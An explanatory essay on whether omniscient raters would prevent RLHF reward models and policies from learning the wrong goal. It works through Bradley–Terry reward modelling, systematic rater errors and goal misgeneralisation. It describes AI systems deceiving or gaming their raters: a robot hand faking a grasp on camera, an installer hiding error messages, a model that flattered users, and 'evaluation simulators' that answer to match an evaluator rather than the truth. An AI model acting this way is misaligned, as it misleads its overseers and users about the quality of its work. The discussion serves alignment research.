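# Would omniscient human raters stop learned reward models from generalising differently from intended values?

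## How human ratings become a learned reward, and what an omniscient rater would be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots. People rate what a system produces, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the system to score well on those predictions. But people make mistakes in their ratings, and the mistakes follow patterns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, has argued that a system which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. In 2023 Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth worked through that argument in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Near the end, Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient, and Wentworth answered roughly yes. But omniscient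 raters would still leave some things underdetermined, meaning that different goals could fit everything that happened in training.

Wentworth's illustration was a system that might learn either "happy humans" or "ratings indicating happy humans" as its goal. If the raters never err, the two always occur together in training, so no example favours one over the other. After training, a system that gains control of the rating database can fill it with good ratings while the humans are miserable. Tyre asked how the two could ever differ if the raters know everything. The answer depends on what counts as a rating and on how much "omniscient" covers.

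### From comparisons to a trained system

Developers learn a reward from people because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a model's answers. They use preference data as a proxy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A survey of the same name by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and train it to imitate good answers that people have written. Then they show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

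One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data includes the prompt and which answer was preferred and which rejected, but not the annotator's reason, which may have been accuracy, the caveat or just the length.

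Next comes the reward model, the learned function that predicts ratings. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final layer and putting in its place an output that gives a single number, the reward r. To get from comparisons to numbers they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

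Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 2 and the Zuma answer a 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers Ramaphosa. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and equal rewards would make it 50%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose Ramaphosa, the penalty is 0.31. If the model had scored the two answers the other way round, the penalty would be 1.31, and training would push the scores towards swapping places.

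Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would do as well as 2 and 1. A reward of 12 therefore means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point when it distinguishes reward models from systems that output probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, and that the reward far from any labelled example is learned rather than observed.

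The formula also assumes a rater who wavers. With an omniscient rater who always picks the better answer, no finite gap in reward is best, because a wider gap always makes the observed choice more probable. The size of the fitted gaps then depends on technical matters such as when the developers stop training. Flawless comparisons of this kind therefore give a flawless ranking but don't measure how much better one outcome is than another, which a system needs to know when choosing between gambles. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons in general carry no precise information about the intensity of a preference.

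In the last step, the developers train the policy, the system that will answer users. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that the imitation stage produced. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the policy may find and exploit the places where the scores are wrong.

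*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the Bradley–Terry form as dominant in current reward modelling, while *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on automatically written grading criteria, describes a shift towards reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict. The difference matters little for the question about omniscience, because both kinds of model have to score answers that no human has rated.

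### What can come apart

Suppose a rater watches a recording of some people and presses thumbs-up because they look happy. The developers' intended values concern whether those people are actually happy. The rater's judgement is the belief that they are, based on what the recording showed. The recorded rating is the database entry for the thumbs-up. The learned reward is the score that the reward model assigns to this recording, and the model can also score recordings that no rater has watched.

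Casper and colleagues describe human feedback as depending on who the rater is, the context of the rating, and a "rendering function" that turns the system's output into what the rater sees, such as a two-dimensional picture of a three-dimensional scene. Any of these can introduce an error. Their description is more careful than the usual one, which treats feedback as just a person's opinion plus noise.

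*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates the gap between values and judgement with a small example. An AI assistant installs software for a user and can redirect error messages so that they never appear on screen. If the user takes a clean screen as a good sign, a failed installation gets a better rating when its errors are hidden than when they are visible. The paper distinguishes the true return, which is the total reward a course of events brings, from the return the human would expect given what was visible. Standard RLHF learns the expected return if it has unlimited comparisons and events fully determine what the human observes. For an omniscient rater, the expected return would equal the true return.

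A recorded rating can differ from the rater's judgement for reasons other than a slip of the finger. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, and the company's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users may have misjudged the answers, or they may have pressed the button to express something other than a judgement of quality, but in either case the training system received only the press.

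The learned reward can differ from the recorded ratings simply because there are so few ratings. People rate a very small subset of possible prompts and answers, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Casper and colleagues classify this as a fundamental limitation that remains even when every training label is correct, though they add that better sampling of examples can and should reduce it.

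If we treat omniscience as a fact about the rater's mind, it closes the first of these gaps, between values and judgement, but it does not change the database or the extrapolation.

### Two learners, two places to go wrong

RLHF trains two systems, a reward model and a policy, and both have to generalise. The reward model may score new cases wrongly, and the policy may acquire a goal that earns high scores in training but leads to unintended behaviour afterwards. If an omniscient rater replaced the reward model and scored every answer throughout training, there would be no reward model errors. But the policy would still learn from a finite number of correct scores, which do not determine what it will pursue in situations unlike those it met in training.

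Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it in two parts: the system performs optimally by the training objective throughout the training conditions, and under new conditions it performs optimally by some other objective and very badly by the original. The second part excludes plain incompetence, such as a robot falling over in the rain. A robot that walks expertly to the wrong building may have misgeneralised its goal.

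Wentworth's account is mostly about the policy. In it, training first gets the AI to optimise for one of its own internal concepts, and that concept then generalises differently from what the ratings stood for. He thinks an AI could well have a roughly human concept of happiness, but he would still bet against its planning using that concept as the target. The worry is simpler for a reward model, because it only maps cases to numbers and does harm through whatever people train or select with it. The underlying difficulty is the same for both, since each is fitted to a finite set of ratings and then applied to cases outside it. Either can also fail alone, because a policy can faithfully pursue the scores of a bad reward model, and a policy trained on a perfect reward model can end up with a different goal.

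### How much does the rater know?

The phrase "suppose the raters made no mistakes" may refer to any of three assumptions, some much stronger than others.

The most modest version is error-free labels, meaning that every label in the training set is correct. Developers could get fairly close to this by leaving out the hard cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Humans can reliably label what happened as long as a weak AI runs the machinery and its plans are simple enough to follow. A stronger AI might swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, and the same humans would mislabel the result. Friedl and colleagues give a version with computer code. An engineer correctly labels every snippet in the training set as correct or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in code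 written to fool people. "Predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" then fit the training labels equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a system that learns the second an evaluation simulator, and they prove that a training method which is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce one even when every training label is correct.

Their theorem requires the evaluator to make mistakes somewhere outside the training set. An omniscient rater, in the sense Tyre's question needs, would judge every possible case correctly, so this condition fails. A system that predicts such a rater's honest judgement predicts the truth in every case. Tyre therefore had reason to be puzzled. The two goals never differ if "rating" means the rater's judgement, though they still differ in some cases if it means the press of a button or the entry in a database.

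It also matters how many cases an omniscient rater has actually judged. Lang and colleagues restate a result by Skalse and colleagues that assumes raters see everything that happens and their choices vary randomly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Under those assumptions, the choice probabilities for all pairs of possible courses of events determine the true return of each one, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The result requires the probabilities for every pair, but an omniscient rater who has answered a hundred thousand questions has compared at most a hundred thousand pairs.

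An omniscient rater could know every fact and still want the wrong things. To rate "correctly", the rater must also share the intended values, and those values must be definite enough for a correct rating to exist. Casper and colleagues collect reports in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which omniscience would cure, but some probably reflects real differences over what is good, which would remain. Even "happy" is ambiguous. Wentworth points out that how happy people say they are during an activity matches poorly with what they remember afterwards or predicted before. The thought experiment has to stipulate what counts as correct in such cases.

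Tyre's own fallback assumes only that the AI knows nothing the raters don't. This would require a complete solution to what Christiano and colleagues call eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot observe. In the vault example, a system that foresees the camera showing a fake diamond would have to reveal the fake, and the raters would mark the plan down. If neither the raters nor the system knew about the fake, the label would be wrong, but the system could not have planned to fool anyone. The assumption therefore removes the system's advantage over its raters without guaranteeing correct labels. Removing that advantage takes more than sharing sensors. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. The AI and the operator receive the same data, but only the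 AI can interpret it to work out the shape and distance of nearby objects.

Wentworth said that ratings from such people might be safe to train on. But he thought training on ratings would be a silly way to use that much access to an AI's internals, and that developers should try to set the system's goal directly. He added that the ratings could still fail, because training could select for fixed habits that happen to fool the raters without the AI ever thinking about fooling them, which would leave no such thought for anyone to read.

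## How rater errors teach the wrong goal, and what omniscience removes

Yudkowsky published his argument about ratings in 2022, as item 20 of a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Most people call the list the "List of Lethalities", but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hosts it on its site as *AGI Ruin*.

In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, which are regular enough to describe briefly and predict. A system that learns faithfully from human feedback therefore learns the errors too, and ends up with a wrong description of what people prefer. He holds that this is true however the AI is designed, because the best explanation of people's ratings has to include their mistakes, and a good enough learner will find that explanation. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised what it had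 learned would kill the raters.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre first thought that a reward model slightly off in a predictable direction should lose people a little value, and asked why it would kill them. Wentworth answered that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests data that is roughly right. A reward model can be slightly wrong everywhere without doing much harm, but one that is wildly wrong somewhere is dangerous because a strong optimiser will seek out those cases. In one of his first examples, an everyday one, someone who has been to a theme park remembers the roller coaster and forgets most of the queues. Wentworth's rough guess was that the queues might take up 95% of the day and 30% of the memory. A rating given that evening would overstate how much the visitor enjoyed the day, and the next visitor's rating would be too high for the same reason.

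Wentworth also distinguished what happens if an AI optimises hard for ratings, which is the subject of item 20, from whether training on ratings would produce such an AI. Item 20 doesn't rule out that an AI trained on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people would simply learn to make people happy. So the argument also needs a reason why training would produce an AI that optimises for ratings instead.

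### Why concepts nearer the button predict the labels better

One reason comes from an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, a now-defunct site where Yudkowsky explained many alignment problems. Developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach the AI what they mean, they have User1 place various objects on the pedestal and User2 press a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry there. The button presses are the labels, and each ends a causal chain: a farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges it to be a strawberry, and presses the button.

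The developers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, which is near the start of this chain. But "things that make User2 think of strawberries" and "whatever leads to a button press" also separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and they do it better. A model of User2's judgement already takes account of strawberries, because strawberries usually cause that judgement. It also covers plastic copies that would fool User2, whereas a model of strawberries contains nothing about User2. In one variation, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither facts about strawberries nor User2's psychology can explain that label, so the most accurate predictor would have to include banana peels on the control room floor.

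The Arbital article concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent learner, the best model of the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed". This is slightly too strong, because that model predicts the labels better only if User2 makes mistakes. If User2 never misjudges anything or presses the wrong button, "is a strawberry" and "leads to a button press" predict exactly the same labels, so being nearer the button doesn't make the second concept a better predictor.

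An AI that was unsure which concept the developers meant could test this by making a realistic plastic strawberry. An ordinary User2 would be fooled and press the button, which would be evidence for the wrong concept. An omniscient User2 would not press it, which would rule out concepts that include plastic strawberries. However, an AI that pressed the button itself would still get a positive label.

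The problem may also stay hidden for a long time. An AI might understand strawberries well before it understands User2, and until then the intended concept would be the best one it had. Arbital considers forbidding the learner from explaining the labels through a model of User2. But the AI might instead learn a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that in effect describes what would fool User2. The article suggests that developers could respond by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough.

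### Why ratings pay better

The strawberry argument is about prediction, which is what a reward model does. Wentworth made the corresponding argument about the policy. An AI might have a concept of human happiness and also a concept of the process that produces the ratings. Pursuing either earns the same reward wherever the two agree in training, but pursuing high ratings earns more wherever they differ, because ratings are what the training rewards. Training strengthens whatever earned more, so it pushes the AI towards the ratings.

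An early experiment with human feedback shows the effect in a simple system. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. The method worked well on many tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to hold its empty hand in the camera's line of sight, where it appeared to be grasping them, and the evaluators preferred those clips. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

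The robot presumably didn't know that evaluators existed. Its hand movements varied, some happened to look like a grasp from that camera angle, and training reinforced them. So the failure doesn't require an AI that thinks about its raters, although such an AI could find many more errors to exploit. The repair is also some evidence for Tyre's suggestion about omniscience, because the white lines gave the evaluators one piece of information they had lacked, and those movements no longer fooled them.

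How developers collect ratings also matters. Tyre distinguished a dynamic scheme, in which people rate what the AI itself produces, from a static one, in which they rate a fixed collection of descriptions. The dynamic scheme selects for errors, because bad outputs that look good get high ratings and become more common, while those that look bad become rarer. A fixed collection doesn't change in response to the ratings, so it may contain only a few errors. But Tyre noted that the same selection then happens later, when a policy trained against the resulting reward model learns to exploit that model's errors.

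### What 100 predictable mistakes are worth

A small calculation shows how strongly rater errors can push a reward model towards the wrong goal. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 "good" or "bad" labels are wrong. One candidate rule predicts each label from the intended values. The other predicts it from the rating process, including the raters' habits. Assume that each rule gives probability 0.99 to the label it predicts and 0.01 to the opposite one.

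The standard score for such a rule is a penalty of log2(1/p) bits per label, where p is the probability it gave to the label that occurred. If the rule gives its predictions probability 0.99, the penalty is log2(1/0.99), about 0.014 bits, for a correct prediction and log2(1/0.01), about 6.64 bits, for a miss. Each miss therefore adds log2(99), or about 6.6 bits, more than a correct prediction would.

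If the 100 errors are systematic, the rule based on the rating process predicts all of them and the rule based on intended values misses all of them. The first rule therefore fits the labels better by 100 × log2(99), or about 663 bits. If the errors are random, knowing about the raters doesn't help predict them, so both rules miss the same 100 labels and fit equally well.

| The 100 doubtful labels | Misses by intended values | Misses by rating process | Lead of the rating process |
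|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic errors | 100 | 0 | about 663 bits |
| Random errors | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A difference of 663 bits means that the labels are about 10^200 times as likely under the rating-process rule as under the intended one. Only an enormous initial bias towards the intended values could outweigh that. The rating-process rule is presumably longer, since it has to describe the raters' habits as well, and a learner that favours short descriptions would penalise the extra length. But this penalty would outweigh the better fit only if the habits took more than 663 bits to describe.

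The lead is proportional to the number of systematic errors. With ten errors instead of 100, it is still 66 bits, or odds of about 10^20 to 1. Raters who are right 99.9% of the time would therefore still leave considerable pressure toward the wrong goal. That pressure disappears completely only when raters make no predictable errors.

### The objection from noisy labels

Neural networks can learn well from very bad labels, which seems to count against the claim that rater errors teach the wrong goal. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly chosen labels for every correct one. The networks still got more than 90% of test digits right. If they can cope with labels that are mostly wrong, an error rate of 1% ought to be harmless.

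In the digit experiment, a picture of a 3 has the label 3 about 10.9% of the time, and each of the other nine labels about 9.9% of the time. The correct label is still narrowly the most common, so a network that gives the most probable label will be right. Because the errors are random, no other rule predicts the labels better than the truth does. When the researchers steered the wrong labels towards one class, accuracy fell as that label became nearly as common as the correct one, and it was around 50% when the two were equally common.

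Systematic errors are concentrated in one recognisable kind of case. Suppose the 100 errors in the calculation all fall on clips in which the robot's hand is between the camera and the ball. The data is then 99% correct overall, far cleaner than the noisy digits, but 0% correct for that kind of clip. A network trained on it will learn the wrong answer for those clips and still score 99% on any test with the same mix of clips. The danger therefore depends less on the overall error rate than on whether raters are usually wrong about some identifiable kind of case.

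*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested something closer to the real situation by training strong language models on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included. The strong models generally did better than the weak one, so they had not simply learned to imitate it. But they copied its errors much more when the researchers made those errors easy to predict. Both findings are compatible with the calculation, though the first suggests that real networks don't move to the best-predicting rule as readily as an ideal learner would. This gives some reason to doubt that the 663 bits would have their full effect in practice.

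A reward model is more vulnerable to rater errors than a digit classifier in one respect, because it uses the whole probability and not just the most likely label. If raters choose the better of two answers 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of about 2.9 between the two rewards. If some habit of the raters lowers this to 70% for one kind of answer, such as correct answers that contain bad news, the gap shrinks to about 0.8. The better answer still ranks first, but a policy trained on these rewards will now give it up for a smaller gain in something else, such as a friendlier tone.

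### Learnable mistakes, and raters who make none

Friedl and colleagues proved a version of the argument for AI systems that answer questions. Their theorem is about "learnable mistakes", cases where, given everything the AI can observe as it answers, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose 70% of the code snippets written in a certain style are faulty, but an engineer passes 90% of them as correct. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. When it sees the style, it should believe the snippet is probably faulty. But it can learn the engineer's mistakes because they are tied to the style, and answering "correct" would earn it 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for "faulty". If the engineer instead misjudged a random fifth of all snippets, the verdict on snippets in this style would still be "faulty" 62%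 of the time, and the AI would do best by giving its honest opinion.

According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. An AI is "robustly capable" if its answers are the best possible by the training reward under every set of conditions considered. The proof starts from the fact that the reward depends on matching the evaluator. The best answer is therefore the evaluator's most likely verdict, and a robustly capable AI gives that answer even when it believes something else.

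The proof applies to almost all environments in which the AI makes a single decision. It assumes that the AI's answer affects only its own reward, so the AI can't manipulate the evaluator. The theorem also describes an ideal system, and real systems may not find the best answers. Within these assumptions the conclusion is certain, whereas the result for error-free labels is only that the AI may become an evaluation simulator.

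An infallible evaluator can't make learnable mistakes, as they note, so the theorem doesn't apply to omniscient raters. In another of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and an infallible video review checks every decision after the match. If the referee gets a reward for each correct decision, the best policy is always to report whatever seems most likely. The referee will sometimes make a bad call because the linesmen were wrong, but has no reason to report anything other than what they believe. An omniscient evaluator is therefore enough to make honesty the best policy, even though the referee is not omniscient.

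Omniscience removes this advantage. In the calculation, the rating process's lead falls from 663 bits to zero, and in Wentworth's argument, pursuing ratings no longer earns more in any training case. But the labels don't push the AI towards the intended values either. Wentworth told Tyre that other factors would then decide which goal the AI learns, such as how simple each goal is to represent.

Yudkowsky wouldn't expect the tie to turn out well. Other items on the list that MIRI hosts don't depend on rater errors. In item 16, he argues that even systems trained on an exactly correct objective won't end up pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is that evolution selected humans very strictly for passing on their genes, but humans don't pursue that as a goal. In item 21, he adds that goals lack a kind of correction that beliefs get. An AI with a false belief will make predictions that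 fail, and training will correct the belief. But if an AI's goal matches the reward on every training case and departs from it only elsewhere, no such failure occurs in training. Omniscient raters would answer item 20, but not items 16 and 21.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

The robot's evaluators made mistakes because the camera showed them only one angle. Lang and colleagues analysed the general case of RLHF in which raters have an incomplete view. In their model, a rater can overestimate or underestimate how good a course of events was. A policy's average perceived return equals its average true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation.

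Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best to the rater raises the perceived return and lowers the true return, unless the same policy is best in both respects. The perceived return therefore rises relative to the true return, which can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by increasing overestimation, and overjustification when it reduces underestimation but lowers the true return in doing so.

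Some made-up numbers for their software installer, which can hide its error messages, show both effects. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user and a failed one 0, and a user who sees a clean screen thinks there is an 80% chance of success. The user then rates a clean screen 4, whether the installation succeeded (worth 5) or failed with its errors hidden (worth 0). The installer could also print a long log to prove that it had succeeded. Reading the log takes time worth half a point, so that outcome is worth 4.5, and the user rates it 4.5.

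The long log gets the highest rating, and the quiet success and the hidden failure get the same rating. An omniscient user would rate the quiet success at 5, the long log at 4.5 and the hidden failure at 0, which is the right order. Suspicion alone wouldn't correct the order. Lang and colleagues include a number for how strongly the user suspects that an empty log conceals an error. If the user in this example thought the chance of success was only 20%, a hidden failure would earn 1 point instead of 4, but so would a quiet success.

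A rater can also see everything and still misunderstand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats a rating as a sum over features, where each feature contributes the amount the rater believes is present multiplied by how much the rater likes it. In one example, the rater scores four pieces of code and cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice. Because the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, their dislike of vulnerabilities never affects a score, and the four scores would be the same if they loved vulnerabilities. A system that learned from these scores could reward code for being vulnerable.

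Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice. Suppose validity is worth 3 points to the rater and a vulnerability −10. The rater gives −7 to the code with the noticed vulnerability and 3 to the code with the missed one. These scores seem to contradict each other, because both pieces of code are valid and vulnerable. But a learner that knows what the rater believed can treat the 3 as the score for valid code without a vulnerability, and subtract it from −7 to get −10, the value of a vulnerability.

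So a learner can recover the right values from a fallible rater if it knows how the rater goes wrong. This is a demanding alternative to omniscience. Lang and Forré accept that nobody is likely to know a rater's beliefs exactly, and propose using large pretrained models to build a representation flexible enough to include those beliefs.

The example also shows a limit on what better raters can do. If the rater had noticed the vulnerability in the first set of four, those four scores would have determined all the values. But if none of the four had contained a vulnerability, even a rater who never missed one would have told the learner nothing about how bad vulnerabilities are.

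### When full knowledge makes a rating right

A rater whose verdicts are always correct must know the facts, share the intended values, weigh the facts soundly and report the result honestly.

Lang and Forré point out that even a rater who could identify every relevant feature might be unable to turn their own values into a number. For example, more information helps someone choose between two jobs up to a point, but they still have to decide how much a shorter commute is worth. A rater with all the facts but poor judgement might consistently give too much weight to whatever is most vivid, which would also be a systematic error.

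Honesty is a separate condition, which Friedl and colleagues build into their model by assuming that the evaluator always rewards their own best guess. A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue gave an example of how honesty can fail. Asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say that no sum is too great. They may know that the money could save more children elsewhere, but people don't like to say so. In the calculation above, the rating process still leads by 663 bits whether the 100 predictable errors come from ignorance or from politeness.

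The hardest condition to state is that the rater holds the right values. Some philosophers have tried to derive right values from knowledge. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want. He describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus is a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances, and who reasons without error about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

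If a theory of this kind is right, an omniscient rater is much less mysterious, because the good is whatever people would want with full information, and the rater has full information. But the rater has to consider what it would want in the other person's place, as the informed self in Railton's theory does when he considers what he would want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position. For example, someone who knows how every detective novel ends has no use for detective novels, so an omniscient rater who didn't account for other people not knowing the endings would rate them all badly.

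David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be informed in the way such theories require. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives. A person raised in a closed religious community experiences its customs as the way things are, and nobody who vividly remembers living in ten other ways can have that experience. The informed self might live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel thought that even this wouldn't guarantee good judgment about any one of the lives.

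In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objected that so much information would change the person who received it. Lonnie-Plus might have a different character from Lonnie and care about different things. It is then unclear why Lonnie should accept Lonnie-Plus's verdict any more than a well-informed stranger's.

These objections are serious for Railton's theory that the informed person's desires determine what is good. They are less damaging to the thought experiment about raters, where the rater only has to get the answer right, whatever makes it right. But that works only if the rater's omniscience covers facts about what is good as well as ordinary facts. Asking Tyre's question then means assuming that there are such facts, at least wherever ratings are needed. This is easy to accept in a clear case like a hidden installation failure,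 but it is a large assumption when the rater has to judge whether an exciting life is better than a calm one.

Developers also use many raters, and people who agree on all the facts may still want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an ordinary reward model that learns from such people, without knowing who gave which answer, ranks the options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives. The reward model ranks options this way because, when every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data best when each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so options with more wins get higher rewards.

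Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% prefer B. If these are the only two options, A gets the higher reward even if the minority care much more, because each rater's choice counts once.

Now we add a third answer, C. The majority rank the three A, B, C, and the minority rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C among 60% of raters, which gives it a count of 1.2. B beats A among 40% and C among all raters, which gives it 1.4. The reward model now prefers B, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody ranks C first.

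Even if every rater in this example were omniscient, honest and perfectly consistent, the order of A and B would still depend on whether the developers had included C in the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range would show the developers that raters disagree about that answer, but the developers would still have to decide whose preferences should count and by how much.

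## Why error-free labels still fit more than one goal

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth responded to Tyre's puzzle about omniscient raters by saying that the goals "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans" would give the same outputs during training. He would expect them to generalise differently outside it. Tyre said this didn't sound like a minor problem, but that it was a different problem from biased ratings, and they postponed discussing it.

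Earlier in the conversation, Tyre had given a reason to think the problem might be small. Suppose an AI gets a trillion examples of situations that Tyre would call happy, such as picnics, camping trips and rainy days with a book, along with near misses such as camping and hating it. Tyre's idea was that the examples only have to narrow the possible values to a region small enough that any differences within it are harmless, rather than to a single point. Tyre wouldn't much mind if the AI decided that computer emulations of people having fun were better than biological people, but would be horrified if it made beings that acted as if they were having fun and experienced nothing.

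Everyone at the picnics in the training set is conscious, whether or not they are having a good time. An omniscient rater could tell a conscious picnicker from an unconscious one but would never need to make that distinction when labelling this data, so even a trillion correct labels would contain no evidence that consciousness matters.

### Correct choices, wrong preferences

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An AI assistant must infer Alice's preferences from two flights she has booked. It scores each flight using a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that rank Alice's choices first.

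Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to choose +1, −5 and +2, which would mean that Alice enjoys spending money and flying at night.

| Booking | Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
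| 1 | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | Cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights put Alice's choice first each time. Alice made no mistakes, so knowing more wouldn't have improved her choices. Each time, she took the only non-stop flight. Her dislike of stops explains both bookings, so the other two weights can vary widely and still fit them.

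Suppose the next choice is between two non-stop flights, one by day costing 4 and one by night costing 9. Under Alice's weights the day flight scores −4 and the night flight −12. Under the assistant's weights they score 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight, which she would hate. This is a distinguishing case because the two goals agree on all the training data but rank these flights differently.

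A correct label rules out only the goals that disagree with it. If Alice had made this choice during training, it would have ruled out the assistant's weights. But weights of +0.5, −5 and −3 fit all three choices and would still make the assistant book the more expensive of two otherwise identical daytime flights.

### The proof that training may pick the wrong goal

Friedl and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They start with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what, with circles for facts about the world, squares for an AI's decisions and diamonds for its reward. In their code example, one circle represents whether a snippet of code is correct, another represents the engineer's verdict, and a square represents the AI's answer. Arrows run from the answer and the verdict to the diamond, because the reward depends on whether the two match.

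The diagram has two versions. In the one for ordinary code, an arrow runs from the code's correctness to the engineer's verdict, because the engineer can see whether the code works. The version for code with very subtle faults has no such arrow, because the engineer has to guess. Training uses only ordinary code, but the AI may encounter code with such faults later.

In the mathematics, an AI is a rule that takes the current conditions and returns a way of behaving. A robustly capable AI is one whose behaviour is optimal under all the conditions considered. For example, an AI that reports the weather might learn that its wind gauge has jammed at zero. If it were robustly capable, it would stop reporting no wind and infer the wind from its other measurements.

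Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both under every training condition. A rival goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, under some condition, every behaviour that is optimal for the rival is very bad according to the intended goal.

In their Lemma 1, they assume that training may produce any AI that is robustly capable under the training conditions. They conclude that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent rival, training may produce an AI that pursues the rival in new situations. They prove this by considering an AI that pursues the rival goal perfectly everywhere. Under the training conditions, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals, so this AI also behaves optimally for the intended one. Training may therefore produce this AI, which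 will do very badly by the intended goal under the conditions where the two goals diverge.

Theorem 5.2, the result about error-free labels, follows from applying Lemma 1 to two goals. The intended goal is to give true answers, and the rival goal is to match the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator never errs in training, the same answers are best for both goals there. But the goals diverge if the evaluator errs outside training, and Lemma 1 then applies.

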